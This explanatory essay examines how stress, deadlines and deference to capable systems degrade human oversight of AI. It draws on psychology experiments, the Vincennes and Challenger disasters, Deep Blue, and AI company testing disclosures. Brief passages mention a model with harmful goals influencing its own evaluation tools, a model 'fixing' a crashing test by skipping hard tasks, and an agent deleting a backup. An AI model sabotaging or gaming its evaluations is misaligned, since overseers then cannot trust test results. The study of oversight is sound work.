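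Some of this disagreement is probably noise. Parslow and Rose point out that people who make random mistakes can look more cautious than they are, because of how the experimenter lists the options. Results from selected subgroups are also hard to interpret. Buckert and colleagues found more risk-taking for gains only in the 26 people whose cortisol rose strongly. The experimenters randomly assigned people to stress but not to a strong cortisol response, so those who responded strongly may already have differed from the others.

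New studies still find that stress affects risk-taking, but in opposite directions. In *Acute stress differentially influences risky decision-making processes by sex*, Gray, Malone and Shields (2025) found that stress increased risky hypothetical choices among 147 people, though the underlying changes differed between men and women. A thesis from the same year, *Neural correlates of acute-induced stress and decision-making under risk*, reported fewer risky choices after stress.

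It is unclear whether stress makes people less patient. If it does, it could lead a tester to skip a check that would prevent trouble next month. Forbes and colleagues combined 11 experiments in which people chose between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later, and found no clear effect of stress (−0.18 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.57 to 0.20), though the interval is wide enough to leave room for a moderate one. An earlier meta-analysis had found a moderate to large effect, but it included questionnaires about stressful lives alongside experiments that induced stress. Results conflict for tasks in which people have to discover the long-term consequences themselves. *Trait Anxiety Leads to “Better” Performance?* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2024) found that stressed men made fewer choices that were better in the long run, while *Acute Stress Improves Long-Term Reward Maximization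 in Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Byrne, Cornwall and Worthy, 2019) reported the opposite.

Stress therefore most reliably impairs working memory on demanding tasks. The next most reliable effects are that people think less flexibly and are more easily distracted. Stress does not dependably make people take more risks, become impatient or fall back on habit, so the evidence does not support expecting a stressed executive to become reckless or a stressed tester to become timid.

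### Deciding too soon

The gambling experiments put all the relevant numbers on the screen, whereas much of the difficulty of oversight lies in deciding what to look at and when to stop looking. In *Decision Making Under Stress*, Keinan (1987) studied this process by asking 101 students to solve multiple-choice problems on a computer that recorded which of the possible answers they examined. Students threatened with electric shocks were more likely to answer before they had seen every option, and they went through the options less systematically. They had no time limit, so a lack of time does not explain why they stopped early.

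This is the laboratory result that most resembles a tester accepting the first plausible explanation for a strange score. It also fits the findings on memory, since people who can hold less in mind will find it harder to compare six explanations than two. But it comes from a single experiment with students and short puzzles, and it has far fewer replications than the working memory result. Starcke and Brand also suggest that stress may lead people to decide unsystematically, without considering every option, but they offer this as a possible explanation for their results and did not measure it.

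Stress may also make it harder for people to notice that they have decided badly. *Self-Knowledge Dim-Out* reports that stress impairs metacognitive accuracy, which is how well people's confidence distinguishes their right answers from their wrong ones. This differs from calibration. A tester who is right 80% of the time and always feels 80% confident is perfectly calibrated, but can't use that confidence to decide which results to check again.

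Organisations might narrow their search in a similar way. In *Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) proposed that a threatened organisation takes in less information, concentrates decisions at the top and relies on its established routines. Suppose a rival releases a stronger model and an AI company's leaders feel its survival is at stake. Two executives might take over a release decision that a wider group would normally discuss, and judge the new model with the tests that worked for the last one. Staw and colleagues thought this response could work well against a familiar threat. It does harm when the situation has changed too much for the old routines to work, which is always possible with a new AI model.

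Staw and colleagues built their thesis from existing experiments and case studies, and later tests have supported only parts of it. Gladstein and Reilly (1985), in *Group Decision Making under Threat*, ran a management simulation with groups of business students. Threatened groups used less information but did not hand more control to their leaders. Prospect theory, an account of how people weigh gains and losses, predicts instead that people who expect to lose take bigger gambles to avoid the loss. A company under threat could therefore become more rigid or more reckless, and the thesis does not settle which.

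### The inverted U

Managers sometimes defend pressure with an upside-down U-shaped curve, in which performance improves as people become more aroused, peaks, and then falls as they become overwhelmed. People usually trace the curve to a 1908 experiment by Yerkes and Dodson, which measured how fast mice learned to choose between two boxes when the wrong one gave them an electric shock. Stronger shocks produced faster learning throughout the range when the boxes were easy to tell apart, but medium shocks worked best when the boxes were harder to tell apart. Later psychologists turned this result into a general law, although only a few mice received each level of shock and Yerkes and Dodson didn't measure arousal or stress.

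Field studies of people give the curve little support. Muse, Harris and Feild (2003), in *Has the Inverted-U Theory of Stress and Job Performance Had a Fair Test?*, reviewed 52 studies. Nearly half found that performance fell as stress rose, and very few found an inverted U. But they argued that most of the studies had not tested the theory fairly, because few included people under very little stress. The laboratory evidence has the same gap. Shields and colleagues found that harsher stressors impaired working memory more, but they compared stressed people with alert, motivated volunteers and fitted a straight line, which cannot show a peak.

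The inverted-U curve relating stress to performance is probably true in the weak sense that a half-asleep monitor would do better with some stimulation. It doesn't help much in deciding how hard to push a team, because nobody can say in advance where the peak lies. A manager who moves a launch forward can explain a worse performance by saying the team was past the peak, or a better one by saying it had not reached it.

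A different approach looks at how people appraise a demand. In the model behind *The effects of challenge and threat states on performance outcomes*, people who believe they have the resources to cope experience the demand as a challenge, which tends to help performance, while people who feel it exceeds their resources experience it as a threat. Two testers with equally fast pulses could then perform quite differently, depending on whether they have the tools and colleagues they need.

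### Weeks of strain and nights without sleep

Shen and He (2026) conclude in their review, *The Effects of Chronic Stress on Decision Making*, that chronic strain impairs executive functions and increases risk-taking. In *Cognitive function in clinical burnout*, Gavelin, Domellöf and colleagues (2022) found that burnout patients scored about 0.4 standard deviations lower than healthy people on tests of executive function and attention. That is about twice the effect of acute stress on working memory, but the patients were ill enough to seek treatment, and some of the difference may have existed before they burned out.

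In *Psychosocial stress reversibly disrupts prefrontal processing and attentional control*, Liston, McEwen and Casey (2009) studied stress more like that of the weeks before a launch. Medical students who had spent a month preparing for a major exam were worse at shifting attention than less stressed students. A month after the stress ended, the difference had gone. The study was small and did not assign students to the exam at random, but the recovery makes it less likely that the stressed students had always been worse at the task.

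The evidence on sleep loss is stronger because researchers can deprive volunteers of sleep. *A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Short-Term Sleep Deprivation on Cognitive Variables* (Lim and Dinges, 2010) found that people who had lost a night or two of sleep had many more lapses on simple attention tasks (0.78 standard deviations), while the accuracy of their reasoning barely changed (0.13, not statistically significant). A tired monitor may therefore discuss a suspicious log sensibly but miss the important line in the next one. Tired people are also poor judges of their own condition. In *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness* (Van Dongen, Maislin and colleagues, 2003), some volunteers were limited to six hours in bed a night for two weeks. By the end, their attention was about as bad as after a night without sleep, or worse, yet they reported feeling only slightly sleepy.

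Two randomised trials in hospital intensive care units, both led by Christopher Landrigan, tested whether shorter shifts prevent mistakes, and they had opposite results. The 2004 trial, *Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors in Intensive Care Units*, took place in one Boston hospital and compared a traditional schedule, with shifts of 24 hours or more, to one that limited shifts to about 16 hours. Junior doctors made 136 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the traditional schedule and 100 on the shorter one.

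The 2020 trial *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts* compared similar schedules in six children's intensive care units. This time the doctors made serious errors more often on the shorter shifts, with 97 per 1,000 patient-days against 79 on the longer ones. Errors rose at three hospitals, stayed about the same at two and fell at one.

The most likely explanation is workload. The Boston hospital added a doctor to the rota to cover the shorter shifts. In the later trial, hospitals mostly relied on the same number of doctors, so each looked after 8.8 patients on the shorter shifts and 6.7 on the long ones. When Landrigan and colleagues adjusted for the number of patients per doctor, the increase in errors disappeared. This adjustment cannot prove that workload was the cause, because they had not assigned workloads at random, and shorter shifts also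 mean more handovers, in which information gets lost. The two trials suggest that a rested doctor with too many patients can make as many mistakes as a tired one with fewer, not that sleep is unimportant. An AI company that shortens its testers' hours without hiring anyone or dropping any tests could run into the same problem.

### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an attacking F-14 fighter. The case is relevant to AI oversight because the ship's computerised combat system, Aegis, tracked the aircraft correctly, but the crew misjudged what the plane was doing.

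The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport shared by civilian and military aircraft. The ship was turning hard, loose equipment was falling, and one of its guns had jammed. The crew knew that an Iraqi aircraft had killed 37 sailors on another American ship, USS Stark, the year before. An operator reported an identification code that the crew associated with F-14s, and crew members then called out that the aircraft was descending towards them. The ship's recordings show that it was climbing and transmitting a civilian code. The captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire less than four minutes after learning of the possible threat.

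The Navy's official inquiry, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that "stress, task fixation, and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role". The inquiry thought that once crew members believed they faced an F-14, they unconsciously made the data fit, which it called "scenario fulfillment". Nobody had measured the crew's stress, so the inquiry inferred it from the conditions on board and from the gap between what people remembered and what the system had recorded. Confirmation bias could have produced the same mistake in a calm crew that expected an attack, and the short time available would have made it hard to correct.

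Critics dispute the emphasis on stress for other reasons. John Barry and Roger Charles argued in *Newsweek*'s *Sea of Lies* (1992) that Rogers had chased the gunboats into Iranian waters and that the Navy had concealed this. If so, the captain's earlier decisions helped put the crew under that pressure, and an explanation that starts with stress in the control room leaves those decisions out. David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate USS Sides, also thought Rogers had been too aggressive. Carlson had tracked the same aircraft and decided it was not a threat. His crew was not under attack, which fits the inquiry's account, but it also had a different captain and different equipment.

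Roberts and Dotterway (1995), in *The Vincennes Incident*, proposed that the reports of a descending aircraft may have involved no distortion. Aegis first labelled the airliner 4474, then changed its number to 4131 to match the label used by the Sides. The number 4474 passed to a distant aircraft that was descending. Anyone who looked up the old number would have read the screen correctly but reported on the wrong plane.

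The screens also showed altitude only as a number, without indicating whether it was rising or falling. To know that the airliner was climbing, a crew member had to remember earlier readings and compare them with the latest while the ship was under fire. Laboratory experiments suggest that stress makes this kind of task harder, and an arrow on the display would have made the comparison unnecessary.

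## What does time pressure do to people who check AI systems?

The captain of the Vincennes had less than four minutes to decide whether to fire. Even a calm crew would have found the decision harder with so little time to double-check the aircraft's altitude. Time pressure often causes stress, but it also affects judgement more directly, by making people decide on less evidence. Several research teams have studied this by putting a timer in front of people who were taking advice from an AI system. They mostly tested online volunteers on puzzles and short texts, so the results are only a rough guide to how professional testers behave. The evidence from AI companies consists of a few disclosures and press reports.

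### How speed costs accuracy

Psychologists often describe quick choices between two answers with the *drift-diffusion model*, which Roger Ratcliff applied to memory experiments in 1978. Suppose a reviewer has to decide whether an agent's log is harmful. The reviewer keeps a running total of evidence, which starts at zero. Reading moves the total towards the right answer at an average rate v, while random noise of size s pushes it up and down. For a harmful log, the right answer is at +a and the wrong one at −a, and the reviewer decides as soon as the total reaches either bound. The chance of being right and the mean time to decide are

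P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av/s²))

mean time = (a/v) × tanh(av/s²)

where tanh is a function that climbs from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. Reviewers who set their bounds further out take longer, but noise is less likely to carry them to the wrong answer. The table uses s = 1 and arbitrary units of time.

| Reviewer | Rate v | Bound a | Mean time | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very careful | 1 | 2 | 1.93 | 2% |
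| Starting point | 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 12% |
| Hurried | 1 | 0.5 | 0.23 | 27% |
| Tired, or facing a harder log | 0.5 | 1 | 0.92 | 27% |

Compared with the starting point, the hurried reviewer gets through more than three times as many logs in an hour and makes about seven times as many mistakes. A manager who counts only finished reviews would see this as an improvement. The tired reviewer makes errors just as often as the hurried one but takes four times as long, so a company needs to know both speed and error rate to tell whether a reviewer is hurried or tired.

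The bound a is the amount of evidence a reviewer requires before giving either answer, and a hurried reviewer requires less. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 makes discrimination worse, with d′ falling from 2.36 to 1.23, even though the reviewer reads each line as well as before. A high decision threshold corresponds instead to starting the total closer to "harmless". Suppose a reviewer starts a quarter of a unit in that direction because an automated monitor has already passed the log. The share of harmful logs missed then rises from 12% to 21% with the bound at 1, and from 27% to 54% with the bound at 0.5. If AI advice shifts where people start, the model predicts that wrong advice will do much more damage when they are in a hurry.

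The model leaves out a lot of what overseers do. In the model, evidence simply arrives, whereas someone with a month of agent logs has to choose which ones to open. Under pressure, that person might read the agent's own summary instead of the logs, which changes the quality of the evidence as well as the amount. The model also allows only two answers, so it can't represent a tester who stops looking before thinking of the correct explanation, which is close to what Keinan's students did under threat of electric shocks. Finally, every extra moment helps in the model, but reading a log for another hour won't reveal what the agent did if the log doesn't record it.

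### Hotel reviews and a 30-second limit

In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) tested whether pressure changes how well people use AI advice. They asked 302 online participants to distinguish genuine hotel reviews, taken from travel websites, from fake ones invented by paid workers. People typically get only about 55% right on this task, compared with 50% by guessing.

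Each participant judged a review alone, saw the AI's answer, and then confirmed or changed the judgement. The AI's advice was wrong for half of the reviews, by design. Everyone judged eight reviews in each of these conditions:

- **Bonus:** $0.50 for each correct answer.
- **Penalty:** the same bonus, but also a loss of $0.80 for each wrong answer.
- **Time limit:** the same bonus, but only for correct answers given within 30 seconds.

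Participants also belonged to one of three groups. One group saw only the AI's answer. Another saw the answer with highlighting on the words that had influenced it. The third saw a short explanation written by ChatGPT. Haduong and Smith had asked ChatGPT to justify whichever answer the AI gave, so its explanations for wrong answers read as fluently as those for right ones.

Accuracy alone cannot show whether people use advice well, so Haduong and Smith used two measures from earlier research:

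relative AI reliance = (wrong first judgements corrected after right advice) / (all wrong first judgements followed by right advice)

relative self-reliance = (right first judgements kept after wrong advice) / (all right first judgements followed by wrong advice)

Someone who always follows the AI scores 1 on AI reliance and 0 on self-reliance, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse. Appropriate reliance requires high scores on both. In each condition, a typical participant had only about two chances to correct a mistake and two to resist bad advice, so individual scores mean little. Averages over about 100 people per group are more informative.

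Without a time limit, the written explanations improved scores for both AI reliance and self-reliance. Under the time limit, both scores fell by a statistically significant amount, cancelling the gain. The penalty also significantly reduced self-reliance among people who saw written explanations, by about 8%. Among those who saw highlighted words, both scores also fell under the time limit, but the penalty improved AI reliance and left self-reliance unchanged. Across all groups, pressure was associated with lower self-reliance and slightly lower accuracy in the statistical models, but had no clear effect on AI reliance.

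Haduong and Smith conclude that the time limit made people rely more heavily on the AI, and one participant described doing this. But heavier reliance doesn't explain the results for written explanations, because it would have made people accept more right advice as well as more wrong advice. Under the time limit, people given written explanations corrected fewer of their own mistakes and abandoned more of their right answers. Their decisions to switch became less closely related to whether the advice was right, possibly because a written explanation helps when people can notice that it is weak, and noticing takes time.

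Participants also rushed more than they had to. They averaged about 20 seconds per review under the limit, compared with about 30 seconds without it, so most had time to spare. The penalty made people spend 40% longer on their first judgement and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. The task was so hard that looking longer may not have helped much. A deadline can do more harm to the work of professionals who would find the problem given enough time, so the experiment may understate how much rushing harms skilled work.

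### When does hurry make people defer?

How much people defer to an AI depends partly on whether they see its advice before they have thought about the case. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues gave volunteers logic puzzles in which they chose medicines for sick aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a workable but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one the other 20%. In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with no timer or with a countdown showing a recommended 60 seconds per puzzle.

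When the advice appeared together with the puzzle, the timer raised *overreliance*, the share of flawed recommendations that people followed, from 41% to 59%. When people had to answer alone before seeing the advice, overreliance rose from 36% to 44%, a difference that could be due to chance. Accuracy scores showed little of this change. On a scale that gave half credit for the inferior medicine, people who saw the advice first scored 0.77 without the timer and 0.74 with it, while people with no AI fell from 0.66 to 0.51. The AI's advice was usually good, so it prevented most of the loss of accuracy that hurrying would have caused. That helps someone who only needs to choose medicines, but an overseer is there to catch the cases in which the system is wrong, and the hurried group caught fewer of them.

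An earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues alternated five-minute blocks with and without a timer. After working under the timer, people kept up roughly the same pace without it. They may have learned a fast way of solving the puzzles and seen no reason to stop using it. If the same happens at work, a reviewer who gets used to skimming before a launch could go on skimming afterwards. But the experiment took only 20 minutes, so it can't show how long such a habit would last.

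Experienced professionals also rely more on AI when rushed, though the difference is smaller. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task with AI two weeks later, with a ten-second countdown for half of the images. A reliance score of 0 meant that an expert's estimate stayed the same, and 1 meant that it changed to match the AI's. Moving from 20% to 30% when the AI's estimate was 40% scored 0.5. Average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it.

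The experts abandoned correct judgements for wrong AI advice equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 cases under each condition. In those cases, their estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without. With so few cases, this is weak evidence. Some of the changes may also have had nothing to do with the advice, because an expert who looks at the same image two weeks later will give a somewhat different answer even without AI.

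Other experiments have found less reliance under time pressure. Swaroop and colleagues describe work by Cao and colleagues in which people had to answer before seeing the AI's recommendation. Cutting the time for the first answer did not consistently raise reliance, while cutting the time for reconsidering usually lowered it. This may be because changing one's mind takes effort, so people in a hurry tend to keep the answer they already have, which is the AI's if the advice came first and their own if it came second. The rise in reliance among Rosbach and colleagues' experts fits this explanation, because the AI's estimate was on the screen when they looked at the image again.

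### Starting with the AI's answer

Testers at AI companies read many documents and results and then write an assessment. They rarely choose between two answers on a screen. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) used a task closer to testers' work. Its 393 participants read seven documents about contaminated water, including a leaked company estimate and an activists' pamphlet. They then wrote an essay on whether a city should drop its lawsuits against the polluter in exchange for the polluter's offer to deal with the contamination. They had either 10 or 30 minutes, and some could use a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4o for all or part of that time. The essays earned points for valid arguments, references and judgements about whether a source was trustworthy, and lost points for errors.

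| Access to the chatbot | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Throughout | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| Final third of the time | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| None | 2.8 | 5.8 |

With 10 minutes, people did better if they had the chatbot from the start. With 30 minutes, those who began alone seemed to do better. This reversal was statistically significant overall, but the differences among the 30-minute groups were not, and in the 10-minute groups early access had a clear advantage only over late access. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the value of AI help depends on the time available than that early help harms people who have plenty of time.

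The gain from the extra 20 minutes matters more for oversight. It was about 3 points for people who had no chatbot, but only 0.7 for those who had used one for the first third of their time. These early users added almost no arguments of their own when they had more time. A company might gain little by giving testers an extra week if the testers have already adopted a model's summary of the results. Testers who look at the results themselves before reading the summary would probably use the time better. With 30 minutes, people who used the chatbot only at the end also wrote essays that were less one-sided than those of people who never had it.

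Zhi and colleagues saw no case of the chatbot misrepresenting a document, so they did not test whether hurried people notice false summaries. GPT-4o is much weaker than the models that testers now use. A stronger model would probably raise the scores of people who start with it, but it could leave them with less reason to read the documents.

### Testing against a deadline at AI companies

Anthropic said in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that its staff, "under time pressure", used the model extensively to debug its own tests and help analyse the results. The company warned that a model with harmful goals could influence the tools meant to measure its abilities. It also warned that, as models improve and timelines stay short, teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

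Anthropic did not consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6. It believed its current training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals of its own, and it had found no evidence of such goals in this one. The weight of that second reason depends on how good the tests were, and the reasoning is partly circular if Opus 4.6 had worked on any of them. Outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, provided a check that depended less on Anthropic's own tools.

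Both reasons concern sabotage, but an ordinary mistake seems more likely. For example, a test might keep crashing the night before a deadline, and the model might fix it by skipping the tasks that cause the crash. If those are also the longest and hardest tasks, the score now reflects an easier test. This can happen without bad intentions from the model or from the staff, who accept the fix because the test finally runs. Anthropic's disclosure doesn't establish that anything like this occurred, but it does describe the conditions in which hurried people would be least likely to notice.

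Time pressure came up again with Claude Opus 4.7, in April 2026. Anthropic had another model, Claude Mythos Preview, review the alignment assessment of Opus 4.7, the part of the testing that looks for harmful goals and behaviour. According to the published comment, the assessment took place under real time pressure and some questions remained unexplained. A model's comment is weak evidence about working conditions, but Anthropic chose to publish it. The system card for Claude Opus 4.8, in May, has no separate section on time pressure, unlike the one for Opus 4.6. Anthropic may have had more time, or may have organised the document differently.

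Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review of Mythos Preview before staff could use the model more widely as an agent inside the company. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic acknowledged that the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, while it was monitoring internal use. It also acknowledged that long-running tasks on networked computers were hard to test thoroughly in such a short time. The institute concludes that testing before deployment is still necessary but can't be the main means of control.

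A day can be enough for some kinds of test, because a company can run thousands of short ones at once. If a model misbehaves in one session out of every 1,000, then 500 sessions have about a 39% chance of showing it at least once, and 3,000 sessions have about a 95% chance. More computers can make up for a shortage of time in these tests, but they don't help with behaviour that emerges only after three days of continuous work. Someone also still has to read the suspicious transcripts.

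In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had also squeezed tests for catastrophic risks from GPT-4o into a single week to meet a launch date. One employee said that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, though it recognised that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the team responsible for the tests said that a week had been enough to complete them, but that this was not the best way to do it.

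In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that some of OpenAI's testers now had days to examine new models, down from months. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the process more efficient, which is plausible, since calendar time is a poor measure of how much testing gets done. But one person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. Also in April 2025, METR said that it had tested OpenAI's o3 model in a relatively short time and with only simple supporting tools. These reports are now old, and none compares what testers found in a short period with what they would have found in a longer one.

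### Challenger and the burden of proof

A deadline can also change what people have to prove. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints, and the forecast was below freezing. The coldest earlier launch, with joints at about 12°C, had produced some of the worst leakage past the seals. The engineers recommended waiting until the joints were at least that warm.

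NASA had already postponed the flight several times and planned a record number of launches that year. Its managers challenged Thiokol's recommendation against launching, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then left the call to confer, and one told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. When they rejoined the call, they recommended launching. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people on board.

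Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the presidential commission that investigated the accident that a contractor normally had to show it was safe to fly, but at this meeting the engineers had to show beyond doubt that it was not. Lund gave a similar account.

When evidence is incomplete, a decision can depend on whether the rule requires proof of safety or proof of danger. The engineers had only a few hours to prepare their charts, which left out most of the flights without seal damage and so made the effect of cold look doubtful. Among the 23 earlier flights with usable records, all four with joints below 18°C had suffered damage to these seals, compared with three of the other 19. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley's *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989) used the full record to estimate that a launch at about −1°C had at least a 13% chance of catastrophic seal failure. A rule that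 requires proof of safety would forbid a launch at those odds, but one that requires proof of danger could allow it, since the shuttle would probably have survived.

Release decisions often involve ambiguous evidence. Suppose a tester finds, on the day before a launch, that a model gave unusually detailed help with a dangerous experiment in two of 40 attempts. The result could be a real ability or a fault in the scoring, and finding out would take a week. If the launch goes ahead unless someone proves a problem, the uncertainty counts in favour of release. This can happen without anyone openly lowering the safety standard, if they treat the date as fixed and ask the tester to justify moving it. In signal detection terms, the deadline has raised the decision threshold for delaying the launch.

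In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan disputed that schedule pressure was the main explanation for the decision to launch. She traced how NASA and Thiokol had treated the O-ring seals since the early flights. Hot gas was not supposed to damage the O-rings at all. When it did, engineers analysed the damage, concluded that the seals had enough margin, and approved the next flight. Each safe return made the damage look more normal, until both organisations officially treated it as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*.

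In Vaughan's account, the managers followed the rules and didn't knowingly risk the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. NASA had often delayed launches for safety. Its managers routinely demanded hard data from contractors, and the engineers' case looked weak by the standards both sides used. Vaughan did think pressure to keep flying mattered, but mainly because it had shaped what people regarded as normal over several years.

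Vaughan's account better explains why experienced people accepted damaged seals for so long, since the pressure of one evening cannot explain that. Boisjoly's testimony still helps explain why a direct warning failed to stop this launch. The two accounts suggest different remedies. If the deadline had been the whole problem, another day might have been enough for someone to plot all the flights. If people had already come to see seal damage as routine, they could have spent that day confirming that the risk was acceptable.

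AI companies could normalise problems in their testing in the same way. In the system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic repeated a warning from the previous model's card that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out dangerous levels of ability. Repeating a warning can be a sign that people have got used to it, though Anthropic also responded to this one by committing to report on the potential for sabotage. Thiokol and NASA had responded to the seal damage too, with years of analysis and a redesign that was under way when Challenger launched, but they kept flying in the meantime.

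## How does facing a more capable system change an overseer's judgement?

The engineers who warned against launching Challenger understood the booster seals better than the managers who overruled them. People who oversee advanced AI often have the opposite problem, because the system may be better than they are at the work they are checking. The world chess champion Garry Kasparov faced a similar problem in May 1997, when he lost a six-game match in New York to IBM's computer Deep Blue. He was Deep Blue's opponent, not its overseer, but he also had to judge when it was right and when it had made a mistake.

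### Kasparov and Deep Blue

Kasparov won the first game. He resigned the second after Deep Blue's 45th move, believing his position was lost. Hours later, analysts found a queen move that seemed to force a draw. Hartston (1997), in *Chess*, reported that IBM's team then tested this move on Deep Blue, which took several minutes to evaluate it as a draw.

In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), the statistician Nate Silver traced the mistake to the end of the first game, when Deep Blue was losing and made a move that lost at once, though it could have held out longer. In a passage quoted by Boyd (2015), Silver thought this convinced Kasparov that "the counterintuitive play must be a sign of superior intelligence". A bug had caused the move. *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?* (BB+) quotes a memoir by Deep Blue's chief designer, Feng-hsiung Hsu, who wrote that the bug had troubled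 the team for over a month and that a colleague fixed it that night.

Murray Campbell, another of Deep Blue's engineers, gave a similar explanation in *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* (Foo, 2014). He suspected that Kasparov missed the draw because he assumed the machine would never have allowed one. Campbell called this a theory that only Kasparov could confirm.

Through his aide, Mig Greengard, Kasparov told Foo that the idea was ridiculous and that the odd move had no effect on his later play. Greengard thought Kasparov became disoriented in the second game instead, after he set a trap that computers usually fell for and Deep Blue avoided it with a very strong move. Greengard said that Kasparov then had to wonder whether the machine made mistakes at all, and gave it "the benefit of the doubt" over a move that he would have tested against a human. After the match, Kasparov wrote that the machine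 had shown "a very human sense of danger" (quoted in Nautilus' *Why the Chess Computer Deep Blue Played Like a Human*, 2014).

Greengard's version is more convincing than Silver's because it comes from someone close to Kasparov and concerns moves made shortly before he resigned. In both versions, though, Kasparov mistakenly took one impressive or mysterious move as evidence that Deep Blue's other moves must be sound, when it could play brilliantly at move 37 and badly at move 45.

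Kasparov may also simply have missed a difficult move. The Independent's *Chess* column described him as too demoralised to spot it, and The Spectator (1997) said he had let the machine's calculating ability awe him. But Albert Silver (2014), in *Komodo 8*, says that grandmasters, computer experts and chess programs took a while to confirm that the move worked. Deep Blue missed it too. According to its logs, it rated its own position as better by about 1.6 pawns when it made the mistake.

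Later analysis mostly supports the draw. The program Komodo 8 put Deep Blue's lead at about two pawns just before its 45th move, but at only 0.4 pawns after Kasparov's best reply. In a 2017 discussion among computer-chess enthusiasts, one participant reported that Kasparov now called the position lost in his book *Deep Thinking*. In *Kasparov-Deep Thought 1997 (second game)*, MikeGL posted a line of play in which Black still draws, while another participant insisted that White wins every time.

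Resigning was a mistake whichever of them is right, because it guaranteed a loss and the queen move could not have led to anything worse. Kasparov had reason to try the move if he thought Deep Blue might have blundered.

Within a day, Kasparov went from trusting Deep Blue too much to doubting that the computer was choosing its own moves. Its best moves in that game seemed so unlike a computer's that he accused IBM's team of cheating. According to ChessBase's *Deep Blue's cheating move*, he alleged that a human grandmaster had been behind one of them.

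### Four ways to react to a stronger system

Suppose an automated monitor that is right 95% of the time passes an agent's log as harmless, and a human reviewer then looks at the same log. The reviewer's reaction could take one of four forms:

- Justified deference. The reviewer reads the log, finds nothing strong enough to outweigh the monitor's record, and accepts its answer.
- Automation bias. The log is harmful, but the reviewer skims it and misses the important line because the monitor has not flagged it.
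- Doubt of one's own sound judgement. The reviewer notices that the agent deleted a backup and correctly concludes that the log is harmful, then drops the conclusion because the monitor would surely have caught it.
- Defensive dismissal. The reviewer rejects the monitor's answer because accepting it would be unwelcome, perhaps because it suggests that the company no longer needs human reviewers.

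In many experiments, researchers count self-doubt as a kind of automation bias, since both end with a person following wrong advice. But the two need different remedies. A reviewer who skimmed the log has to read it more carefully, while one who found the deleted backup but doubts the finding needs a reason to stand by it. Researchers can separate the two by recording people's answers before they see the advice, as Haduong and Smith did in their experiment with hotel reviews. Kasparov's resignation looks more like automation bias, because he apparently stopped searching before he found the draw.

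There is good evidence that people sometimes give a capable system too little weight. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people who had watched a forecasting algorithm make mistakes became less willing to rely on it, even when they had also seen it beat human forecasters. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own reading of the X-ray, so access to the predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. The evidence that people dismiss these systems defensively is weaker. Neither study establishes that they were protecting their pride, and they may have sincerely overestimated their own accuracy.

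### When is deference rational?

Imagine a system that answers yes-or-no questions and is wrong a share e of the time. An overseer reviews each answer, catches a share c of the wrong ones and wrongly overrules a share w of the right ones. Reversing a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question makes it right, so their combined accuracy is

accuracy = (1 − e)(1 − w) + e × c

The system alone would score 1 − e. The overseer therefore improves accuracy only if

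e × c > (1 − e) × w, or equivalently c / w > (1 − e) / e

If the system is wrong 25% of the time, a reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce only if the share of errors they catch is more than 3 times the share of right answers they wrongly overrule. If the system is wrong 5% of the time, the ratio must be more than 19. The table shows the results for a good reviewer who catches 60% of errors and wrongly overrules 4% of right answers, a ratio of 15.

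| System's error rate | Ratio needed | Accuracy of system alone | Accuracy with reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 75% | 87.0% |
| 5% | 19 | 95% | 94.2% |
| 1% | 99 | 99% | 95.6% |

The reviewer's skill is the same in every row, but as the system gets better, the reviewer goes from improving the results to making them worse. In practice, the decline would probably be steeper, because the errors that remain in a better system are often harder to spot.

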